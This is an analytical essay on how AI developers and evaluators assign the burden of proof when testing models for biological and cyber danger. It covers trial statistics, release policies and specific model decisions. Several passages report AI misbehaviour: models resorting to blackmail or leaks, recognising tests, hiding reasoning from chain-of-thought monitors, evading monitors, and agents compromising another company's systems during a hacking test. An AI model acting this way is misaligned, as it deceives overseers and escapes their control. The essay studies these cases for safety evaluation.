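To count as significant, the difference in the data must be at least about 1.96 times its standard error, or roughly 10 percentage points. If the true difference is 5 points, a gap that large will appear only about 15 per cent of the time. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the developer can truthfully report no significant uplift, even though the model doubles people's chances of success. Detecting the doubling 80 per cent of the time would take about 430 people in each group.

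Many tests have no comparison group. A tester gives a model 100 attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5 per cent, so the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* straight failures is 3 ÷ *n*. A 3 per cent success rate may still be unsafe if a user can tell when an attempt has worked, because the user can keep trying. At that rate, 50 attempts would give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. The tester would need about 3,000 straight failures to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent.

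### Making the study show that uplift is small

Medical researchers reverse the default when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. In a *non-inferiority test*, they first choose a *margin*. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes this as the largest loss of effectiveness an investigator would accept in return for benefits such as lower cost or fewer side effects. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and the trial has to provide enough evidence to reject it.

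In an uplift study, the margin would be the most extra help to criminals that we would accept in return for the model's benefits. The null hypothesis would be that the model helps people by at least that much, and the study would succeed only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift lay below the margin.

If a model makes no difference, a study with 50 people in each group and a margin of 5 percentage points would show that the model's effect is below the margin only about one time in five. A study this small usually leaves the default in place again, but this time the default is that the model is dangerous. That gives a developer who wants to release the model a reason to pay for a bigger study. It would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of clearing a harmless model.

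A developer could undo this by choosing a generous margin after seeing the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI models that make decisions, therefore fixes its margin before anyone sees the data. It also advises a smaller margin for users who would lose much more from a wrong action than from an unnecessary review. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, reports the tightest margin its data would support instead of choosing one. Uplift studies could easily do the same, so that readers who disagree about the acceptable margin could each apply their own.

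Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, come close to proposing the reversed design for AI. They argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm in safety evaluation. They therefore recommend that researchers decide on the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people to detect it 95 per cent of the time. If a study finds no significant effect, they say, researchers should then test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

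Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase in performance, which seems much too large. If about 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, as in the wet-lab trial of novices, a study needs only about 45 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase with 95 per cent power, but about 440 to detect a doubling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would be twice as high if a repeat of that trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, a study designed to detect a fivefold effect could miss a model that raises this risk by well over half.

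### Studies of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example of a test without a margin. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

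OpenAI had made many comparisons, which increases the risk of a false alarm. In 20 tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent with a 5 per cent cut-off. OpenAI therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.25 per cent. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no need for a correction, the difference would have been significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction unnecessary and pointed out that each group had only 25 people.

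The correction is defensible when a false alarm is the main worry, but OpenAI wrote that in this kind of testing a missed danger may be much worse. The words "at most" are harder to defend because they imply an upper limit, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) objected that the study measured people's ability to find information, not to make anything.

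Much larger studies can still put the whole burden of proof on showing danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For each type of weapon, one group had the model, one had only the internet, and one started with the internet and revised its plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

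Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as "material" only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans improved on the practical side when people revised them, but this did not count as material.

Fixing the rules in advance and requiring an effect of meaningful size both improve on OpenAI's study, but each extra requirement makes a missed danger more likely. If a real effect had an 80 per cent chance of showing up in the new plans and, independently, the same chance in the revised ones, it would show up in both only 64 per cent of the time. When Gupta and colleagues write that the biological plans "showed no material uplift", they mean that nobody established uplift under a demanding rule. The same applies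 to their report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon had strengthened its safeguards.

Small studies are still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial that compared how well its new model and another company's helped novices with planning. The report rightly lists the lack of statistical significance among the trial's limitations.

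### The wet-lab trial

The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues tested practical skill instead of written plans. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" and that the results "remain ambiguous". It did not name the trial, but very likely meant this one. Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic staff for their help, though the funding came from two philanthropic organisations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

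Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. As the first section described, slightly fewer people completed all three with AI than without. On most of the individual tasks, however, people with AI did better. The percentages below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

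| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The main result depends on very few people. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have done better than the group without AI. The trial was large enough for the success rates the researchers had planned for, which were 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. But hardly anyone succeeded in either group, so the trial had much less statistical power than planned.

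The strongest sign of uplift is in growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 5.9 per cent, just missing the cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of AI users succeeded, against 63 per cent of the others, with a p-value of 2.5 per cent. Excluding people who attended less often can bias the comparison, though 64 people remained in each group.

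Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, because they thought this would be too conservative when each task measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four separate tasks they compared would have lowered the significance cut-off to 1.25 per cent, and even the result for regular attenders would not have met it. The other research team did correct for multiple tests, and in both studies this choice determined whether there was a significant finding.

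After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They used it to estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.6, and that the chance of at least some benefit is about 86 per cent. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

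Whether the trial is reassuring depends on who has to prove what. If we presume that AI does not help, the main result gives us no reason to change our minds. If the trial has to show that AI less than doubles the success rate, it fails, because the interval for the main result includes rates up to 2.6 times as high. It passes if it only has to show that AI less than triples the rate. In percentage points, the same data rule out an increase of more than about 7 points.

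The trial is more informative about large effects. By the researchers' calculation, it had 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds of success. Someone who began by thinking a tripling and no effect equally likely should, after the empty result, put the chance of a tripling at

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

The same reasoning lowered the chance of a doubling only to 40 per cent. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of AI users would finish, against 12 per cent of the others, which gave many of them reason to revise their views. One of the trial's researchers reports in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that several people did lower their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

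"Ambiguous" therefore fairly describes the trial's evidence on modest uplift, but it understates the evidence against a large uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, counts the trial among studies that "found limited evidence" of a substantial increase in ability. That is accurate but slightly misleading in the other direction, because a reader could easily miss that the trial was poor at detecting a modest increase.

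All of this applies to models from mid-2025. Anthropic says a main reason the results of such studies stay ambiguous is that stronger models arrive before the studies finish. According to METR, setting up this trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Most of the $1.9 million cost was fixed, so METR's post proposes testing several models together about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. It recommends this only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

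### Why tests understate ability

A test measures what a model does under the test's conditions. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for example by letting it reason in writing before it answers, giving it software tools or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation. A determined criminal may work harder than those testers did to bring out a model's abilities.

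Weak elicitation makes a clean result less informative. In the earlier example, the test caught 60 per cent of dangerous models, and a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 5 to 2.3 per cent. If weak elicitation means that the test catches only 30 per cent, a clean result lowers the probability only to 3.9 per cent, although the test report would look the same.

In human trials, participants have to draw out the model's abilities themselves, and their skill at this varies a good deal. Walsh describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which 15 three-person teams planned biological attacks. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with long experience of language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, but the result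 also suggests that unskilled users can make a model look less useful than it is.

The evidence from the wet-lab trial is less clear. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine. But those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result, though better use might have. The models in the trial ran without the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous content, so those filters cannot explain the small effect, but the models' own training may have made them refuse some requests.

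Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues have warned. Better elicitation does not fix this, because a model might cooperate fully with testers and still behave worse when it believes its actions have real consequences. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. Some of those models distinguished tests from real use.

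### Why tests overstate danger

Other tests make models look more dangerous than they are. Developers rely heavily on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks, because they are quick to run. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions about fixing laboratory problems in their own specialities. A few months later, o3 was among the models available in the wet-lab trial, where both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

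The gap makes sense because knowledge is only part of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models gave their participants clear instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

Studies of people working at a computer can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.6 to 6.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. But ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work, and 47 others, who could program, typically did one long task each. The study is good evidence that AI helps novices with biology problems on a screen, but it cannot show how many of them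 could carry out the work by hand. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap within one study. Their experts gave the model's instruction top ratings often enough to pass a threshold for all four types of weapon, but the study found material uplift for only one.

Benchmarks were more useful for judging risk when models did badly on them. Making a weapon takes a certain amount of knowledge, and a model that lacked it, even after good elicitation, could not supply it. A low score could therefore rule out one way a model might be dangerous. A high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because the user may still lack the practical skill. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although those tests alone do not make a strong case that it is high.

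Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar view of the developers' biological tests. It found no strong evidence in them that AI lets amateurs develop biological weapons, but largely because the tests reveal so little. Quick tests of knowledge can mostly no longer settle the question, so more decisions depend on defaults than a few years ago.

### Properties a model could hide

Some of the most serious worries about AI concern what a model is disposed to do, not just what it can do. A model might have a *hidden objective*, an aim it acquired in training that does not show in its ordinary behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that models have no such objectives, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. A model that conceals an objective in every test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

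If a model can conceal a hidden objective perfectly, clean tests provide no evidence about whether it has one. The chance of a clean record is 100 per cent either way. Someone who put the chance of a hidden objective at 5 per cent before testing should still put it at 5 per cent after a thousand clean tests.

If a model conceals a hidden objective imperfectly, clean tests are evidence against its having one. Suppose such a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and misbehaves in one in five of the others. Each test then has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and its chance of passing 500 independent tests is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If we initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 5 per cent, a clean record would reduce it to less than 0.1 per cent.

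If 500 tests all share some giveaway, such as invented companies with implausible names, they are not independent. A model that recognises one as a test may recognise them all, so the 500 tests may provide little more evidence than one. Varied, realistic tests are therefore more valuable than many similar ones. Uuk and colleagues rated none of the 19 studies they reviewed as high in *external validity*, meaning how well findings carry over to real conditions.

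Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to the most serious claims, and accept that tests of behaviour are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure narrower properties such as bias. This fits with Uuk and colleagues' finding that tests of deceptive behaviour gave better evidence than asking models about themselves. If a model deceives people in a realistic test, that shows it can do so, but a test in which it doesn't is much weaker evidence that it can't.

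Seth and Sankarapu want testers to look inside models as well, to support claims that a danger is absent. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If a probe worked that well on a new model and didn't flag an answer, that would be strong evidence that the answer was honest, even if the text showed no sign either way.

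But the experiments show only how well the probes detect the kinds of deception the researchers set up. Nobody knows how often a probe would catch an objective no one has thought to look for, so a probe that detects nothing also leaves the question partly to assumption. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They also observe that outside testers seldom get the access needed to use them.

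A clean test record does not prove that a model has no hidden objective, but it can support a narrower claim. By the rule of three, if a model passes all of 300 independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 1 per cent of situations like those tested. Applying that limit to real use assumes that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, and a tester who relies on this assumption should state it next to the figure.

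## Release decisions when a danger can be neither shown nor ruled out

Since early 2025, several companies have released models that may have passed a capability threshold. Under their policies, the companies had to decide which safeguards to use.

Under a show-danger rule, a company adds stronger safeguards once someone has shown that a model passes the threshold. Under a rule-out rule, it adds them unless someone has *ruled out* danger by showing with enough confidence that the model falls below the threshold. The hypothetical panel that put the chance of danger at 35 per cent would add them only under the rule-out rule. *Precautionary classification* means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because nobody could rule this out.

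### What the policies require

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released all its models at ASL-2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds much stronger protection against misuse, and security meant to stop organised criminals and terrorists, though not a foreign government that specifically targets the company.

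Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adopted the rule-out rule. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The threshold that has mattered most covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

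To keep a model at ASL-2, staff had to write a report making an "affirmative case" that the threshold was sufficiently far away, according to a passage of the policy quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the edition in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, lists what the case must contain. Staff must map the most likely routes to harm and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. They must also try to draw those skills out of versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case succeeds. The policy specifies who bears the burden of proof, but it gives no figure for how confident these two must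 be, only words such as "strong" and "compelling", which leaves them to set the standard of proof.

One step earlier, the same policy has the opposite default. Staff first check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested in full. This means either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in getting more out of a model. If neither applies, the policy requires no further testing unless the officer asks for it. This default applies the presumption that a model much like its predecessor has no new dangerous abilities. The six-month limit keeps a long series of small improvements from going without a full assessment.

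OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. In biology, a model is "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

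Under the framework, the committee must weigh all the evidence, but there is no general rule for cases that deeper research also fails to settle. Some provisions are cautious. For instance, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. Other provisions are more permissive. When OpenAI adapts a model that it has already placed below High, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

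The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an *alert threshold* below each critical level, so that tests give warning before a model reaches that level. A model that reaches the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. This makes a missed danger less likely, but someone still has to decide what to do if the closer assessment is inconclusive. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with weapons in August 2025, Google added safeguards as a precaution.

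### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed these protections but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

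Under a show-danger rule, Opus 4 would also have stayed at ASL-2, so the default determined its safeguards. The test results mattered less than the announcement might suggest. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before they were needed and expected to improve them through use, so a reassuring test result was unlikely to change the plan. The tests did matter for ASL-4, because the policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need that level.

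Anthropic said publicly that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model below the threshold. It set no date for that decision. By February 2026 it was still improving the protections and calling the evidence ambiguous. The lack of a date did little harm in Anthropic's case, because each new model was stronger than the last and so the case for the safeguards grew. But a precaution with no review date can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

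### o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI applied opposite defaults to two models that it could hardly distinguish with its tests. In April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High in any category. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in o3's system card that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. Because o3 was classified below High, OpenAI's policy did not require a report on whether its safeguards were sufficient, though the company did deploy some safeguards.

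Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company again described the model as on the cusp. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gave GPT-5 and o3 the same sets of difficult questions. The table shows the percentage each model got right, next to the scores of human experts answering questions in their own fields.

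| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0 | 41.4 | 22.6 |
| Human pathogens | 58.3 | 53.7 | 30.8 |
| Molecular biology | 49.2 | 48.0 | 32.4 |
| World-class biology | 44.1 | 47.6 | – |

SecureBio compared versions of GPT-5 and o3 without safety training and found them broadly similar. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point at spotting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. On questions about practical know-how that experts rarely write down, o3 still had the best score.

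OpenAI changed its default between April and August 2025, although the evidence had barely changed. GPT-5 would have been below High if OpenAI had treated it as it treated o3, while treating o3 like GPT-5 would have required OpenAI to satisfy itself before release that o3's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI said its main motive was to have the organisation ready for updates to GPT-5 that might be more capable. It had first treated a model as High in July, with ChatGPT Agent.

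OpenAI may well have been unready to apply the full safeguards in April, when it wrote that it was "intensifying" its investment in them. That is an understandable reason to wait, but it is unrelated to how dangerous o3 was. If GPT-5 needed the full safeguards, people had been using a model of about the same ability without all of them since the spring. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, complained in June 2025 that their reports mostly failed to explain how the test results supported the conclusion that a model was safe enough. The same complaint can be made about the o3 decision, because the system card describes the model as close to the threshold but does not specify what further result would have put it over.

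By the end of 2025, OpenAI was applying the precaution to hacking before it had tested the models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high'" in cybersecurity. The score on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for a later model in November. When abilities change that fast, finding that one model is below the threshold may soon be of little use in planning safeguards for the next.

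### The zone of ambiguity

Looking back on its policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that fixed capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It called the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests are too weak to show whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic had warned in a footnote to its 2025 policy that there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

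A test can lose its value when nearly every model passes it, whether dangerous or not. Suppose a model that could help novices make a weapon passes a quick biology test 99 times in 100, and a model that could not help them still passes 90 times in 100. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent should raise it to only 32 per cent after a pass. A fail would lower it to 4 per cent, but new models hardly ever fail.

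Better tests would reduce the number of cases in which a danger can be neither shown nor ruled out, but some would remain because the thresholds are vague. Anthropic's threshold applies to models that "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance. Even if a much larger trial confirmed the wet-lab researchers' estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, a company would still have to decide whether that is significant help. More data can't settle that question because it is about what the policy means. Companies could reduce the problem by setting a numerical threshold before they run the study.

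### Claude Opus 4.6

Another danger is that AI might take over AI research and speed it up faster than people can manage. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached the lower threshold for this danger if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. As a shortcut, Anthropic could rule out the threshold by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

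By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did so well on the automated tests that they were of little use for showing it was below the capability threshold. The system card relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, none of whom thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold and acknowledged that ruling out the capability was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective.

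The survey was worth doing, because people who work with a model every day notice failings that a benchmark misses, but it is thin support for a finding of this kind. Even if we treat the 16 respondents as a random sample of similar staff, a result of none in 16 is compatible with up to 17 per cent of such staff holding the opposite view. The respondents also worked for the company whose release depended on the answer. Officially, Anthropic had to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as it had to with Opus 4 and weapons. This time its leaders accepted weaker evidence, and a requirement to rule out a danger does little if the standard of proof drops whenever the evidence is weak.

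Reversing the default would have changed fairly little. For a model that reaches the threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own aims to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by later models, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6. The company had thus taken most of the precautions while declining to say that the policy required them. This is a sensible way to handle a close call, as long as readers do not take the classification as proof that Opus 4.6 was well short of the threshold.

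### Astra

OpenAI could at first neither show nor rule out that its Astra model was dangerous, but this uncertainty ended within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

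That classification was precautionary. Under a rule that required danger to be shown, Astra would have stayed at High on the same evidence, and the framework would not have called for these safeguards during development.

By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. After that, reversing the default would have made no difference, because OpenAI had shown the danger.

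Tests by outsiders support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's "Hard" challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 17 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so Astra still has limits, but OpenAI's threshold does not require a model to beat every defence.

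The best outside evidence came in December, three months after Astra's release. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's specialists on a simulated company network. The specialists had reviewed the network's security design and had not planted any way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI's Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version that OpenAI also rated Critical, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

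Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for that network under those conditions. The wet-lab trial was far larger but left its main question open. This is partly because an effect as large as going from never succeeding to always succeeding shows up in a handful of runs. Researchers can also let a model attack a realistic network, but they can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. We should therefore expect evidence to settle more questions about hacking than about biological weapons, where defaults will matter for longer.

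Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network in the test and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real attackers often face defenders, so the test overstates how easily the model would succeed against a well-run company. The head start matters less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol had it as well. More importantly, the institute switched off the safeguards against hacking, so its test is strong evidence of what the Astra models can do but hardly any evidence about whether they were safe enough to release with safeguards on.

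For that question OpenAI relied mostly on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made eight would still have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added filters, restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities and deployed monitors that can stop the model mid-task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

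### Safeguards or release

Doubt about a model's abilities did not stop its release in any of these cases. Under both companies' policies, such doubt leads only to stronger safeguards, but doubt about whether the safeguards are adequate can stop a release. The 2025 Anthropic policy restricts release if the company cannot show that its ASL-3 protections are good enough. It first allows temporary measures, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or using a weaker model for that subject. If those are inadequate, Anthropic must withdraw the model, which it expected to happen rarely. OpenAI's committee recommends release only once it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently.

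Limiting precaution to safeguards can be perfectly reasonable. Return to the product manager who thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or 20F, and who puts the chance of danger at 2.3 per cent. Suppose safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of the harm and would cost 0.05F, in computing power and in harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. The manager now has three options:

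- Releasing the model without the safeguards has an expected cost of 0.023 × 20F = 0.46F.
- Releasing it with the safeguards costs 0.05F + 0.023 × 4F ≈ 0.14F.
- Holding it back costs 0.977 × F ≈ 0.98F.

With these figures, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.3 per cent, and holding the model back becomes the best option only above 19 per cent. A company that can't tell whether the chance is 2 or 10 per cent should therefore release the model with safeguards in either case. This is the best argument for what Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-5. The argument depends on the safeguards working, which is why the policies require companies to show that they do.

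The argument also depends on what the safeguards cost. If they cost 0.5F instead of 0.05F, they are worth adding only when the chance of danger is above about 3.1 per cent, so the manager would release the same model without them. If they cost more than about three quarters of F, they are never the best option, and the manager again chooses between an ordinary release and none. A company that takes precautions when they are cheap and drops them when they are expensive may therefore be weighing costs consistently. But a company that bears only part of the harm will usually drop a safeguard at a lower price than the public would want.

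### Whether precaution held because it was affordable

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". Its tests before launch suggested that the filters needed only moderate extra computing power, and it expected adequate security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It acknowledged that the filters would inevitably block some harmless requests from legitimate users, and offered exemptions to organisations it had checked.

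Anthropic had left the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, largely undefined, and it concluded that the protections it had in mind might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached those levels, and it deserves some credit for refusing to define them so that they were easy to meet.

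Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic kept the rule-out rule while it was easy to follow, and changed the policy when following it threatened to become very difficult. Anthropic replies that a promise doesn't protect anyone if nobody can keep it, and that it preferred to say so openly. The critics and Anthropic can both be right. If the stronger protections were impossible, the old policy would in effect have required the company to stop, and some critics think that was its purpose.

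The Astra case suggests that a company will sometimes accept more expense and delay as a precaution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Precaution about Astra was only one of the reasons. The two-week pause followed an incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the ambiguous test results alone.

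OpenAI also did less than a strict reading of its framework required. Under the 2025 text, the company had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls, and on 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework. It wrote the controls it listed in August while development was under way, then judged for itself that it had met them. Even if those controls were the missing standard, as the company could argue, outsiders can't check Astra against requirements fixed in advance, because OpenAI had set none for the Critical level.

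One problem with how AI companies allocate the burden of proof is that the company making the case for release also decides whether it has succeeded. In court, a judge or jury decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory committee's recommendations, although a board committee oversees both. The companies reply that they know their models best, that they consult outside testers, and that waiting for certainty would deprive people of useful tools. Hospitals and software defenders do lose something when a filter blocks them. These are good reasons to let a company choose its safeguards, but weaker reasons to let it be the only judge of whether it has met its own standard.

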